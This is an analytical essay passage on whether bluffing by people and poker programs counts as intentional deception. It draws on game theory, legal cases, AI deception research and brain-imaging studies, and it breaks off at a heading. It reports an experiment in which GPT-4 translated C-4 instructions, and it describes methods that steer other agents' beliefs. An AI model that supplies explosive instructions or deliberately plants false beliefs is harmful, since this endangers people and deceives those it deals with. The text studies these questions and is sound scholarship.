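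Her bluffs are worth 0.25 a hand because Carl would stop calling if he found out that she never bluffed. If he were certain to keep calling half of her bets anyway, never bluffing would earn exactly as much as her table does, and she would have no reason to bluff.

At this level the test gives a result. Ada bluffs so that Carl will keep calling when she has a winning hand. He calls because he can't be sure she has one, so keeping him unsure is her means of getting those calls.

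### Is aiming at uncertainty aiming at a false belief?

Suppose a bank sends out two identical vans, and robbers know that only one carries money. The bank wants the robbers to be unsure which van to follow, but it doesn't need them to believe anything false. Likewise, Ada needs Carl to be unsure whether she is bluffing, and his doubt is justified because one bet in three is a bluff. If deceptive intent means choosing an act because it will make the target believe something false, then aiming to create doubt isn't enough.

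Heidenreich reports that Chisholm and Feehan also count it as deception to prevent somebody from acquiring a true belief. Thomas Carson instead puts withholding information in a separate category, defined as intentionally failing to offer something that would correct or improve another person's beliefs. A player who merely keeps her cards face down is withholding. Ada does more than that, because her bluffs change what Carl can infer from all of her bets. If she never bluffed, every bet would reveal a winning hand. Because she does, Carl assigns a probability of 1/3 to a bluff even when she has the best hand.

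So Ada aims to make Carl less accurate in the hands where she is *not* bluffing. He would have known the truth in those hands if she never bluffed, but now he has to doubt it. His error in the hands where she does bluff earns her nothing on average, but she can't avoid causing it, because Carl can't tell the two kinds of bet apart and so can't doubt her winning hands without giving some credit to her bluffs.

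That is close to a standard example of oblique intent. A judge who applies the traditional definition should find that Ada intends Carl to be in doubt, but not to hold a false belief. A judge who accepts oblique intent can find that she also intends the error in the hands where she bluffs, as long as she understands her table well enough to know that it must happen.

### Who or what holds the intention?

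This reasoning assumes that Ada chose her strategy for its results. With a program, choosing a strategy and playing it may be separate processes. Training produces a strategy, the program stores it, and a search may revise it during play. Designers set all of this up for their own purposes.

A stored strategy is the weakest candidate for intention. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) considers programs that learn by trial and error without any model of the world. After training, such a program acts by looking up what to do in a fixed policy. The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed that an agent intends those effects whose absence would make the act a failure in its own eyes, but a lookup table has no expectations that a result could fail to meet. Ashton and Franklin suggest that Duff's idea might still apply to programs that estimate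 future rewards, since a result can fall short of an estimate. They conclude that such a program can act intentionally, but perhaps only when considered together with the environment that trained it.

Looking up an answer does not excuse a person in the same way. Ashton and Franklin cite the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that a habitual act can be intentional if the person consciously formed the relevant intention earlier. A professional who learned Ada's table knowing what the bluffs were for is still responsible for them, even when no longer thinking about their purpose.

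Designers do not always observe this distinction. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents DeepNash, a program for a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. In one position, DeepNash chased an enemy piece with a low-ranking Scout as though it were the program's highest-ranking piece, and the opponent lost a Spy trying to capture the Scout. The paper describes such play as bluffing "in order to deceive its opponent". That phrase attributes a purpose to the program, but the position shows only that the move deceived the opponent.

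A search during play is a better candidate for intention because it compares the results of different actions. When Libratus worked out a strategy for the later part of a hand, it used the payoffs of the game as it stood. If those payoffs had awarded it the pot without a bet, it would have calculated a different strategy. But the calculation was aimed at an imaginary opponent who might exploit any imbalance, not at the professional at the table.

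The training process passes the test most clearly. In the self-play example, the program began to bluff again after round 6 because the other copy was folding to every bet. If checking had also won the pot, betting would have had no advantage, and the program would have kept checking all of its losing hands in round 7. Bluffing and checking have the same expected value in the finished strategy, but the training process favored bluffs because they made an opponent fold. That opponent was a copy of the program, and training ended before Carl started playing.

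Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, assess intent at the design level. They consider an outcome intentional if the algorithm was structured to cause it, and hold developers responsible even if they did not understand what their system would do. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which deals with chatbots under the European Union's AI law, describes a similar argument that a system's intention can be imputed from its designer's indirect intent. For example, the makers of a companion chatbot may directly intend to give users an artificial friend and indirectly intend to hold their attention for long periods.

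The Singapore Court of Appeal decided a question of this kind in *Quoine v B2C2*, which Ashton discusses. A fault at the exchange, Quoine, left a trading program facing an empty market. With no market data, the program used a fallback price that its programmer had set about nine months earlier, and it sold at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine canceled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. The court reasoned that because the programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the relevant state of mind was the programmer's when he wrote the code. Quoine could not establish that he had known others would accept the price only by mistake and had designed the program to profit from this, so it lost.

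Like Ada's table, the fallback price was a protection its author set in advance, and it made money when the other side made a mistake. By the court's reasoning, a designer who builds a program to seek out and exploit errors is in a different position from one who builds a program to be safe against anybody. This supports the distinction between equilibrium and exploitative play, but applies it to designers. The reasoning may not apply to programs that learn. For those, one commentator on the case suggested treating the program as an agent and the programmer as its principal.

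None of these authors gives a verdict on an equilibrium poker program, so the verdicts below on a program like Libratus are inferences from their definitions.

| Possible holder of the intention | If the pot were coming to the program anyway | Verdict on the bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored strategy | It would bluff as before | No intention |
| Search during play | It would recalculate and have no need to bluff | Aims to stop an imaginary opponent from exploiting it |
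| Training process | It would not have learned to bluff | Aimed at folds by a copy of itself |
| Designers | They would have had no need for a program that bluffs | Intended to win, and knew that winning would involve bluffs |

Whether the designers intended a bluff also depends on the kind of bluff. Brown and Sandholm knew that a good strategy would include bluffs, so they intended bluffing in general, at least obliquely. They did not expect bluffs of many times the pot, so it is hard to say that they intended those. A judge who wants to hold somebody responsible for Carl's false belief has the strongest case against the designers, even though they are the furthest removed from Carl.

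### Does the test find intention too easily?

A thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room, but would leave it off if something else were going to warm the room. By the behavioral version of the test, the thermostat therefore intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that this version may ascribe intent to anything that adapts when an outcome is fixed, a very broad range of systems.

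An experiment by Ward and colleagues with GPT-4 shows how the test can go wrong. A user asked the model to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. Its behavior changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so a naive reading is that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, in which case it never intended the outcome. Or the sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case the model may have intended it. The test works only if the observer can fix the outcome without changing anything else that matters to the system, which is hard to do with a language model.

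Ashton's legal definition is broad in another way, because it counts a result as aimed at if the agent desired it *or* if some other available act was less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this by noting that courts can't see inside a defendant's head either, and infer the aim of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head from the act itself. But the second condition is too broad. Every bet is more likely than a check to make Carl think that the bettor is strong, so every bettor with a losing hand, including Ada, would directly intend that belief. The bomber would also directly intend the passengers' deaths, and few cases would be left to count as oblique intent. For judging bluffs, it is better to require that the agent actually aimed at the result, and to treat other results as side effects.

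The usual defense of behavioral definitions is that ordinary talk about intentions works much the same way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes attributing beliefs as taking the "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires fit its behavior. The paper acknowledges that some philosophers also require internal representations. Ward and colleagues argue that ascribing intent to a system becomes more appropriate the better one can model it as pursuing a goal across many changes in its environment. They prove that for a system that always adapts optimally, and changes its policy only for a strict gain, the behavioral test agrees with the one based on the system's own beliefs and utilities. A thermostat adapts to only one thing, so the proof gives little support for treating it as an agent.

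The test can also find that an effect was not intended, so the definition behind it is not empty. Ward and colleagues apply it to programs trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another program, which had trained with coins in many places, behaved the same way on ordinary levels but changed course to collect coins placed elsewhere.

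The survey *AI Deception* (2025) avoids the dispute by setting intention aside. It calls a system deceptive if its signals produce false beliefs that lead to outcomes in line with the system's objectives. This is a workable way to identify a hazard, but it doesn't establish whether the system aimed to produce those beliefs.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) instead asks for more evidence, urging caution with words such as "deception" unless an experiment can show that the agent gave another a false picture while privately keeping an accurate one. This standard would exclude the thermostat and a language model that repeats an error it cannot recognize. It would not exclude either kind of poker program. Any program that plays Ada's strategy must read its cards before deciding whether to bet, so it has an accurate record of a losing hand when it bets as though it might hold a winner.

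## Did the player model a mind or only behavior?

To give Carl a false belief on purpose, Ben needs some idea of what Carl believes. He may not have learned this from counting Carl's folds for an evening.

### Three grades of opponent model

Ben might have written any of these notes about Carl:

1. A frequency: "Carl folds to 70% of my bets."
2. A type: "Carl is a cautious player."
3. A belief: "Carl thinks I never bluff, because I have shown him only strong hands."

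The frequency summarizes what Carl has done and predicts that he will keep doing it. StratFormer's 15 running counts of folds, calls and raises are the same kind of record.

The type groups Carl with other players, so after a few folds Ben can predict what Carl will do in positions where he has never seen him, for example that he will raise only with a very strong hand. In a poker program, a type is usually one complete strategy from a prepared list. "Cautious" can also mean that Carl hates to lose money, in which case the note does describe something in his mind. But a dislike of losing is neither true nor false, and Ben can deceive Carl only about something Carl could get wrong.

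According to the third note, Carl believes that Ben bets only when he has a winning hand, because of the hands Carl has seen. This belief can be mistaken, and Ben knows that it is. Ben can also tell from the note what would change Carl's mind.

All three notes support the same bluff, which earns 0.4 on average. A program can therefore exploit an opponent for a whole match without any theory of mind, and its winnings don't show which kind of model it has.

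Economists have built models of deception that fully specify the players' beliefs. One can use these models to check whether the deceiver has to represent those beliefs or only the behavior that follows from them.

### The feint at Calais

Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais, and then landed in Normandy. The economist Vincent Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, modeled this as a zero-sum game. The Allies' payoffs are:

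| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | *a* | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

The value of *a* is greater than 1 because a surprise attack is easier at Calais. Before the attack, the Allies can send a free, non-binding message of "Calais" or "Normandy".

In the standard equilibrium, the Germans ignore the message, so it doesn't deceive them. If it contained useful information, the Germans would gain by acting on it and the Allies would lose, so the Allies would do better to make it uninformative. With *a* = 1.4, the Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + *a*), or 42%, and the Germans defend Normandy with the same probability. The Allies' average payoff is 0.58.

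That doesn't explain why the Germans paid attention to a signal that an enemy could easily fake, or why the Allies, if they expected the Germans to believe it, didn't fake an attack on Normandy and take the bigger prize at Calais.

Crawford assumes that many players reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender who expects to be believed will lie. A receiver who expects a lie will do the opposite of what the message suggests, a sender who expects that will tell the truth, and so on. These chains of reasoning produce only two kinds of behavior on each side. Crawford adds a Sophisticated type, who knows how common each kind of behavior is and responds as well as possible.

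| Type | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Allied Truthteller | Says "Calais" and attacks Calais |
| Allied Liar | Says "Normandy" and attacks Calais |
| Allied Sophisticated | Chooses the best message and attack against the mix of Germans |
| German Believer | Defends the place in the message |
| German Inverter | Defends the other place |
| German Sophisticated | Chooses the best defense against the mix of Allies |

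Suppose that 45% of German commanders are Believers, 15% are Inverters and 40% are Sophisticated. A Sophisticated Allied commander who says "Normandy" and attacks Calais beats only the Believers, because Sophisticated Germans know that Liars send this message, so they defend Calais. He earns 1.4 × 0.45, or 0.63. If he says "Calais" and attacks Normandy, he beats both the Believers and the Sophisticated Germans and earns 0.85.

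The second plan works only if Sophisticated Germans defend Calais when they hear "Calais". They do so because Truthtellers send this message too. Suppose that 20% of Allied commanders are Sophisticated, 20% are Truthtellers and 60% are Liars. Then half of those who say "Calais" will attack there and half will attack Normandy. The Germans lose 0.5 × 1 on average if they defend Calais and 0.5 × 1.4 if they defend Normandy, so they defend Calais.

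With Believers more common than Inverters, the feint at Calais is therefore an equilibrium under two conditions:

*a* × (share of Believers) + (share of Inverters) < 1

(share of Sophisticated senders) < *a* × (share of Truthtellers)

In slides with the same title, Crawford (2001) gives an example in which Believers are three times as common as Inverters, and Liars three times as common as Truthtellers. With *a* = 1.4, the Allies should fake an attack on Calais and land at Normandy only if Believers make up less than 58% of receivers and Sophisticated players less than 26% of senders. He considers both ranges plausible. With more Believers than that, the Allies should fake an attack on Normandy and land at Calais. If Sophisticated players are common on both sides, they go back to choosing at random, and every type's average payoff is the same as in the standard equilibrium.

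In the feint, Believers and Sophisticated Germans both defend Calais, but only the Believers have a false belief. The Sophisticated Germans correctly put the chance of an attack on Calais at one half. Crawford writes that rational players in such cases exploit others "but are not themselves fooled". A judge who saw only the German troop movements could not tell which commanders the Allies had deceived.

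It is also unclear whether the deceiver models a mind or only behavior. To find the best plan, a Sophisticated Allied commander needs to know that 85% of Germans defend Calais after hearing "Calais", and that 45% defend Normandy after hearing "Normandy". Crawford describes this information as simple facts about behavior that people could learn from other conflicts. A planner with records of past feints could reach the same decision without considering what any German thought.

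Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, retells an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* in which the deceiver clearly considered his target's reasoning. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee along an easy main road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road, and is caught. The novel gives both men's reasoning. Cao Cao relies on military texts that recommend a show of force where one is weak, and Kongming expects him to think this way. Kongming's plan to deceive Cao Cao with a true signal depended on how he expected Cao Cao to interpret it.

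### Building a false belief over two rounds

Crawford's Believers follow a fixed rule. The target in the twice-played game from Ettinger and Jehiel reasons by Bayes' rule from correct statistics, and still ends up with a false belief. The fullest version of the game is in an earlier working paper by Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), *Towards a Theory of Deception*. Two players, Row and Column, play this zero-sum game twice. The table shows what Row wins from Column:

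| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 5 | 3 |
| Row plays D | 0 | 7 |
| Row plays B | 5.5 | 0 |

In the standard equilibrium, Row averages 35/9 per round, or about 7.8 over both rounds. Now suppose, as before, that half of all Row players (the Coarse type) play U both times, that the other half (the Rational type) play U and then D, and that Column knows only how often each type plays U overall. After an opening U, Column therefore assigns the Coarse type a probability of 2/3, although the correct probability is 1/2. Column then expects another U with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 5/6.

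This error is just large enough to change Column's decision. R is better for Column only if the probability of another U is above 7/9, or about 0.78. Column's estimate was 0.75 before the first move and 0.83 after it. So Column plays L in the first round and R in the second, and a Rational Row player wins 5 + 7 = 12. Against a Column player who knew what each type does in each round, the same plan would win only 3.

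In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, Jehiel (2026) explains why experience may not correct such mistakes. In a complex environment, people rarely see any one situation often enough to learn about it separately, so they rely on statistics that lump different situations together.

The third move, B, makes it possible to see why Row opens with U. In the version that Sobel analyzes, Row has only U and D. U earns 5 in the first round and D earns 0, so Row would open with U even without caring what Column concluded from it. B earns 5.5 in the first round, but Column is then sure that Row is Rational and plays L again, so Row can make at most 5.5 + 5.5 = 11. By opening with U, Row gives up 0.5 now to win 7 instead of 5.5 later.

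By the previous section's test for intention, Row opens with U in order to produce Column's belief. If Column were going to end up with the same belief whatever Row did, Row would open with B and make 12.5. In the two-move version the test shows no such intention, although Row makes the same moves and Column makes the same mistake. The evidence of intention is that Row sacrifices something to produce the belief. Similarly, if Ben passes up a profitable early bluff so that Carl will trust his later bets, a judge learns more from that than from any number of bluffs that paid off immediately.

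Still, Row may not represent Column's belief at all. Ettinger and Jehiel define the Rational player as one who fully understands Column's strategy, which is to play L first, R after a U, and L after anything else. Anyone who knows those three responses can win 12. Sobel describes the same player as someone who understands Column's beliefs, and both descriptions fit the mathematics.

### Is it enough to track a habit that depends on a belief?

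The same ambiguity appears in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026), which studies opponents who respond only to how often a player has chosen each action so far. One such opponent always picks whatever would have done best against the player's past actions. The paper treats this opponent as believing that future play will resemble past play, and counts it as deception to encourage that expectation and then profit from breaking it. A pool shark does this by playing badly until somebody agrees to play for money, then playing well.

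In one game, the opponent wins by matching the player's choice between two actions, but can also take a safe option with a tiny payoff. A player who chooses at random and announces this in advance gets an average payoff of 0. A player who alternates between the two actions gets a payoff of 1 in about every second round, because the opponent always prepares for the action the player has chosen more often so far.

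Ahmadi and colleagues agree with half of the proposed distinction. They define non-deceptive play as following a fixed strategy that everybody knows, so an equilibrium strategy isn't deceptive in their model, however random it is. But their deceiver only has to know the rule that turns counts into responses, and they provide a method for learning to exploit a counting rule that the deceiver doesn't initially know. Their definition of deception assumes that the target has a belief, but doesn't require the deceiver to represent it.

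Ben could do something similar with a more detailed notebook. Suppose he has recorded that Carl folds to 90% of bets after seeing three strong hands in a row, and to 40% after seeing a bluff. Ben starts showing Carl his strong hands so that Carl will fold more. If Carl folds because those hands convince him that Ben never bluffs, Ben is now using his notebook to control that belief, although he has recorded nothing about what Carl believes.

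Ben intends to make Carl fold and is at most reckless about how, though there is some case for calling this intentional deception. The notebook closely tracks Carl's belief, Ben uses it to change that belief, and Carl ends up just as mistaken as if Ben had a theory about him. But a run of strong hands could have made Carl fold by discouraging him, without changing his estimate of how often Ben bluffs. Ben's notebook would look the same, and he would turn over the same cards. Since nothing in Ben's reasoning distinguishes a deceived Carl from a discouraged one, he can't be aiming to deceive Carl rather than discourage him.

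This argument gets weaker as the notebook grows. Suppose Ben knows three kinds of event that affect Carl and four kinds of decision that Carl makes. If Ben tracks only behavior, he needs twelve rules to connect each kind of event to each kind of decision. Representing Carl's belief reduces this to seven rules, three for what changes the belief and four for what follows from it. Ben can also predict a fifth kind of decision once he works out what the belief implies there. If one entry in Ben's notes connects events to decisions in this way, it represents Carl's belief, whatever Ben calls it.

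### Deception by function

Philosophers who define deception by function think a judge can decide whether a player deceived without asking what the player represented. On their view, a female firefly that copies another species' mating flash deceives a male of that species even if she has no idea that he has a mind.

Much of this discussion takes place in sender–receiver games, which can be analyzed without reference to the sender's thoughts. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* explains that a signal's meaning in these games is how it changes the receiver's probabilities, which depends on when senders use it. The post imagines a speaker who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. The framework suggests that the word means "probably a dog, possibly a tree", rather than that the speaker lies a fifth of the time.

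On Artiga and Paternotte's account, Ben's bluffs are deceptive if their function is to cause misinformation. A natural place to look for that function is the history of his bluffing habit. If bluffing paid in the past because opponents took his bets for strong hands, and he kept doing it for that reason, the habit's function is to misinform. If it paid because they hated to risk money, its function is to scare them. So a judge using a functional account still has to ask about beliefs, but about what Ben's earlier opponents thought rather than what Ben represented.

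When a program learns poker through self-play, its bluffs survive training because copies of the program fold to them. But a copy trained by counterfactual regret minimization has only regrets and probabilities of folding, and none of these numbers represents an opinion about the other player's hand. So a bluff could not give the copy a false belief, unless a tendency to fold counts as a belief. Someone who accepts that a male firefly is in error when he flies toward the wrong flash should probably accept that it does, and conclude that the program's bluffs have the function of misleading.

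Neither approach makes deception depend on whether play is equilibrium or exploitative. On a functional account, Ada's bluffs and Ben's can both be deceptive, depending on their history. If deception requires representing the target's belief, then an Ada who follows her table without understanding it does not deceive Carl intentionally, and neither does a Ben who has only counted folds. This second view separates a Ben who has the third note from a Ben who has only the first or second, although both play exploitatively.

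The choice between the two approaches depends on what the judge has to decide. A functional test is enough for protecting players from misleading programs, because the harm is the same whatever the program represents. But blaming Ben for deceiving Carl requires showing what Ben mentally represented.

### Do equilibrium programs already model beliefs?

DeepStack tracked its own possible hands from its opponent's point of view. A program doing the same in Ada's seat would store 1/3, the chance of a losing hand, after each bet. An equilibrium program might therefore seem to come closer to modeling a mind than a fold counter does.

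This number arguably represents a belief. Unlike a count of Carl's folds, it is about Ada's hand. It leaves out the one fact her opponent can't see, it changes with each of her public actions as a sensible opponent's opinion would, and the program uses it to choose its strategy.

But the number doesn't describe Carl. If he thinks Ada never bluffs, he gives her no chance of holding a losing hand, yet the program still stores 1/3. It would store the same number if the other player were a machine that called at random. Carl's behavior can't show that the number is wrong, because the program doesn't use the number to predict what he will do.

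Such a program can represent an observer's ignorance but not an observer's error. It has the information that its hand is a losing one and models an observer who lacks that information, which is more than behavior-reading requires. But the modeled observer always draws the correct conclusions from the public evidence. Deceptive intent requires the player to expect someone else to hold a false belief, and if Carl misjudges how often the program bluffs, the program cannot represent his mistake.

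The search also doesn't choose a bluff to make the observer's estimate less accurate, since equilibrium play is meant to leave the observer uncertain and 1/3 is the correct estimate.

To turn this into a model of a mind, a programmer would need to add a second estimate of what the actual opponent believes, and have the program choose actions by how they would change that estimate. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method close to this. The program tries to influence other agents' beliefs, calculating several steps ahead how they would change under a rule similar to Bayes' rule. The reward, rather than any instruction to deceive, determines whether it moves those beliefs toward cooperation, concealment or confusion. When confusing another agent increases the reward, the program selects an action because of what that agent will come to believe, which is much closer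 to deceptive intent than anything in Libratus or in a fold counter. Its model of the other agents is only as accurate as the rule it assumes they follow, but it would still be a model of Carl in particular, even if it were wrong about him.

### Evidence that separates the grades

The three notes about Carl give the same estimate of how often he calls, so a judge has to find a situation where their predictions differ, ideally one where the same belief leads to a different action.

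Suppose that after Ben bets, the casino can offer Carl a side wager of 1 unit, at even money, that Ben has the winning hand. Ben can pay 0.5 to have the casino make this offer, and he receives 1 if Carl accepts. Carl doesn't know about this arrangement. Thinking that Ben has a winner now makes Carl put money in, whereas in the normal game it makes him keep his money.

| Ben's model of Carl | Predicted calling rate | Predicted rate of accepting the wager | Ben's average from paying for the offer |
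|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency: risks money on 30% of bets | 30% | 30%, if Ben carries the number over | −0.20 |
| Type: dislikes risk | 30% | Below 30% | Below −0.20 |
| Belief: thinks Ben's bets mean winners, and acts on this 70% of the time | 30% | 70% | +0.20 |

Only the third Ben should pay. The judge has to watch Ben's first few decisions, because after that Ben can count how often Carl accepts. One success could also come from luck or from experience with other people in similar situations, so it is better to test Ben in several unfamiliar situations than to repeat one.

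A second test changes what Carl believes but not his record of play or his dislike of risk. During a break, somebody tells Carl in front of Ben that Ben bluffs constantly. If Ben bluffs less on the next hand, he seems to be responding to Carl's new belief. But he might have learned a rule that people call more after such remarks. To check, the judge can arrange for Ben to hear the remark while Carl is out of the room. Ben would still bluff less if he were following the rule, but he would keep bluffing if he were modeling what Carl believes, because Carl has heard nothing.

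When the player is a program, the judge can also ask it what it believes. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes MafiaScope, a tool for questioning language models about their beliefs after every public statement in Mafia, a party game with secret roles. The questions are put to a copy of the conversation, so the answers can't affect the play. They concern who has which role, but a judge of deception would have to ask what the player thinks *another* player believes. Even a correct answer might not affect the program's choice of moves.

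The same paper mentions a study of long hold'em matches in which language models developed something like a theory of mind about their opponents, but only when they had memory that lasted from hand to hand. The need for memory doesn't show whether they modeled minds or only behavior, since counting how often an opponent folds also requires memory.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) designed an experiment to separate good play from belief tracking. Language models played 50-round matches of hide-and-seek, in which each player chooses one of two actions and the seeker wins if the choices match. Some opponents were programs that kept an explicit estimate of what the model would do next, so the researchers could compare the model's score, its prediction of the opponent's next action, and its report of the opponent's belief with the truth.

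A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to play better against an opponent without learning to report that opponent's beliefs accurately. Xie and colleagues trained it to imitate good moves, and its average score as seeker against one of these opponents rose from −13.5 to +2.3. A version that also learned to write out its reading of the opponent improved as well. But in a small test on recorded games, that version's reports of the opponent's belief had an average squared error of 0.016, worse than the 0.011 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time.

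When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was also given the opponent's true belief, it chose the best action in 96% of 54 decisions, compared with 67% without it. When it had to work out the belief from the history of play, its reports were again less accurate than a constant guess. GPT-5.4 could reason from a belief to a good action, which is part of what the third note requires, but it was poor at inferring the belief. A judge who has shown that a program can use information about beliefs therefore still has to show that it had such information when it made the bluff in question.

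## What experiments with people show

Experimenters can stop a human player after every move and ask what they expect the other player to do next. They can also record the player's brain activity during the decision, or change the opponent's face without changing how the opponent plays. These methods can provide evidence about someone like Ben that his bets alone don't.

### Truths that the sender expects nobody to believe

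The stories of the traveler to Pinsk and Kongming's campfires show that a person can deceive with the truth. Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015), in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, looked for such cases in a laboratory. They scanned 34 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, while each played 90 short games as the sender. They excluded five people from the analysis for making too few choices of one kind.

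In each game, the sender saw how much two options, Blue and Red, would pay each player. Blue might pay the sender €15 and the receiver €5, for example, and Red the reverse. The sender then told the receiver either that Blue would pay the receiver more or that Red would. The receiver, who was across campus and knew only the message, chose a color, which determined what both players earned in that game. Both were paid for one game picked at random.

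After each message, the sender also had to say which color the receiver would choose. This answer divides the true messages into two kinds. In the example, a sender who recommends Red and expects the receiver to follow is simply telling the truth. A sender who recommends Red but expects the receiver to choose Blue will earn €15 if that prediction is right, and Volz and colleagues call this sophisticated deception.

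Senders sent a false message in 42.8% of games. Adding the true messages that they expected the receiver to reject raises the total to 65.9%. Both kinds were most common when the two players' interests conflicted:

| Players' interests | Number of games | False messages | Share of true messages that the sender expected the receiver to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | 45 | 60.8% | 59.3% |
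| Sender earns the same either way | 27 | 24.7% | 40.9% |
| Aligned | 18 | 25.0% | 31.7% |

Lies and sophisticated deception each took about 2.6 seconds, slightly longer than the 2.45 seconds for a plain truth. They also activated much the same parts of the brain. Compared with plain truths, both came with more activity in the precuneus, the cuneus, part of the frontal lobe and the right temporal-parietal junction, which earlier studies had linked to thinking about what other people believe. Volz and colleagues conclude that brain activity can reveal an intention to deceive even when the message is true.

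### Expecting disbelief and wanting it

Suppose two senders see the game with €15 and €5, and both truthfully recommend Red. They send the same message, know the same facts and face the same payoffs. If only one of them is deceiving, the difference has to be in how they expect the receiver to take the message and what they hope to gain from it. This is a good reason to look for deceptive intent in a player's model of the target rather than in the accuracy of a message or the strength of the hand behind a bet.

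The senders also couldn't model the receiver by keeping a count of past choices, like Ben's record of Carl's folds, because they never met the receiver or learned what the receiver had chosen. They needed some general idea of how people respond to messages.

That idea could still have been about the receiver's behavior rather than the receiver's beliefs, because the experimenters asked only what the receiver would choose. A sender could answer that question with the simplest of the three grades of opponent model, for example by assuming that people usually do the opposite of what a stranger recommends.

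A sender can also expect to be disbelieved without wanting it. When the players' interests are aligned, a sender who recommends the better color can expect to lose money if the receiver rejects it. Yet senders expected rejection for 31.7% of their true messages in those games. By a rough calculation from the averages in the table, about half of the cases of sophisticated deception came from games in which the sender had no money to gain from being disbelieved. Some of these senders may have wanted the receiver to earn less, but others probably told the truth and doubted that the receiver would trust them. The 65.9% figure therefore probably overstates how often people intended to deceive.

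The 42.8% figure has a similar problem because it includes every false message, whatever the sender expected the receiver to do. A sender who recommends the worse color because they expect the receiver to do the opposite may be trying to help.

Still, the expected rejection rate was nearly twice as high when interests conflicted as when they were aligned. That is hard to explain unless some senders were using the truth to mislead. Those senders may not have thought of this as deception. When the experimenters later asked senders how often they had been deceptive, the average answer was 43.8%, close to the share of messages that were false.

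### What the replication confirmed

Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context*, repeated the experiment in St. Petersburg with 33 people. They excluded six participants who had made few or no true statements that they expected the opponent to reject, and four who had told too few lies. The results therefore describe only the 23 people who used both methods.

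The participants thought they were playing against a person, but a computer generated the opponent's choices at random, so their messages could not have given an opponent a false belief. The participants could still intend to deceive, and the experiment studied that intention even though there was no opponent to deceive.

The main result held up. The right TPJ was again more active during both lies and sophisticated deception than during plain truths. Other results changed:

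| Comparison | TPJ activity in Volz and colleagues | TPJ activity in Zheltyakova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lies compared with plain truths | Higher on the right | Higher on both sides |
| Sophisticated deception compared with plain truths | Higher on the right | Higher on both sides |
| Sophisticated deception compared with lies | Higher on both sides | Higher on the left only |

The last row is relevant to Volz and colleagues' earlier argument that misleading someone with the truth requires more thought about that person's beliefs than lying does. The replication supports this argument only for the left side.

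The two studies also had different results for the anterior cingulate cortex, a region often linked to conflict between competing responses. In the first study, it was more active during lies than during plain truths, which Volz and colleagues attributed to the tension of breaking a norm of honesty. They found no such difference for sophisticated deception. In the replication, the region was more active during sophisticated deception than during plain truths, but there was no such difference for lies. Zheltyakova and colleagues suggest that different analysis software may explain why some results did not replicate.

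### Bluffing against a person and a computer

The sender's task is only loosely similar to poker, where a bet has no agreed meaning and can win the pot directly. In *A Distinct Role of the Temporal-parietal Junction in Predicting Socially Guided Decisions*, Carter, Bowling and colleagues (2012) studied bluffing itself by scanning the brains of 18 volunteers during a game much like the one-bet game. (This is Daniel Bowling, not the poker researcher Michael Bowling.) The player received a high or a low card and chose whether to bet or fold, so betting with a low card was a bluff.

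Each volunteer played against both a person and a computer. According to Live Science's *Brain Region Turns on in Social Situations*, they had met the human opponent and shaken hands, and they knew which opponent they faced in each game. Singer (2012), in *Brain’s bluff*, describes the volunteers as novices. On average, they bluffed with 54% of their low cards, which Carter and colleagues found consistent with equilibrium play. Individual rates ranged from 29% to 73%.

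The researchers divided the brain into anatomical regions and recorded the pattern of activity in each when the card appeared. They trained software to predict from these patterns whether the player would bluff about six seconds later, and calculated how much predictive information each region added to that from the others.

Most regions associated with social thinking helped to predict bluffs against both human and computer opponents. The exception, the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), was among the most informative regions against a person and the least informative against a computer, even though the players bluffed against the computer too (Science Update, *Social Poker*, 2012).

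If TPJ activity reflects thinking about another mind, the same player may have produced similar bluffs in two different ways. The player would have used some idea of what the human opponent was thinking, but bluffed against the computer without one. An average close to equilibrium does not show how players decided to bluff, because a group can bluff at about the right rate without anybody following a table like Ada's.

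Carter and Huettel (2013), in *A nexus model of the temporal–parietal junction*, report that the TPJ no longer predicted bluffs against the person among players who considered the computer the better opponent. Carter told Singer that the region seems to be engaged only when players find their opponent interesting. People may not bother to model the mind of someone they consider a weak player. If so, a judge can't assume that Ben was thinking about Carl's beliefs just because both are human, especially if Ben has a low opinion of Carl.

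### When crediting the opponent with a mind leads to caution

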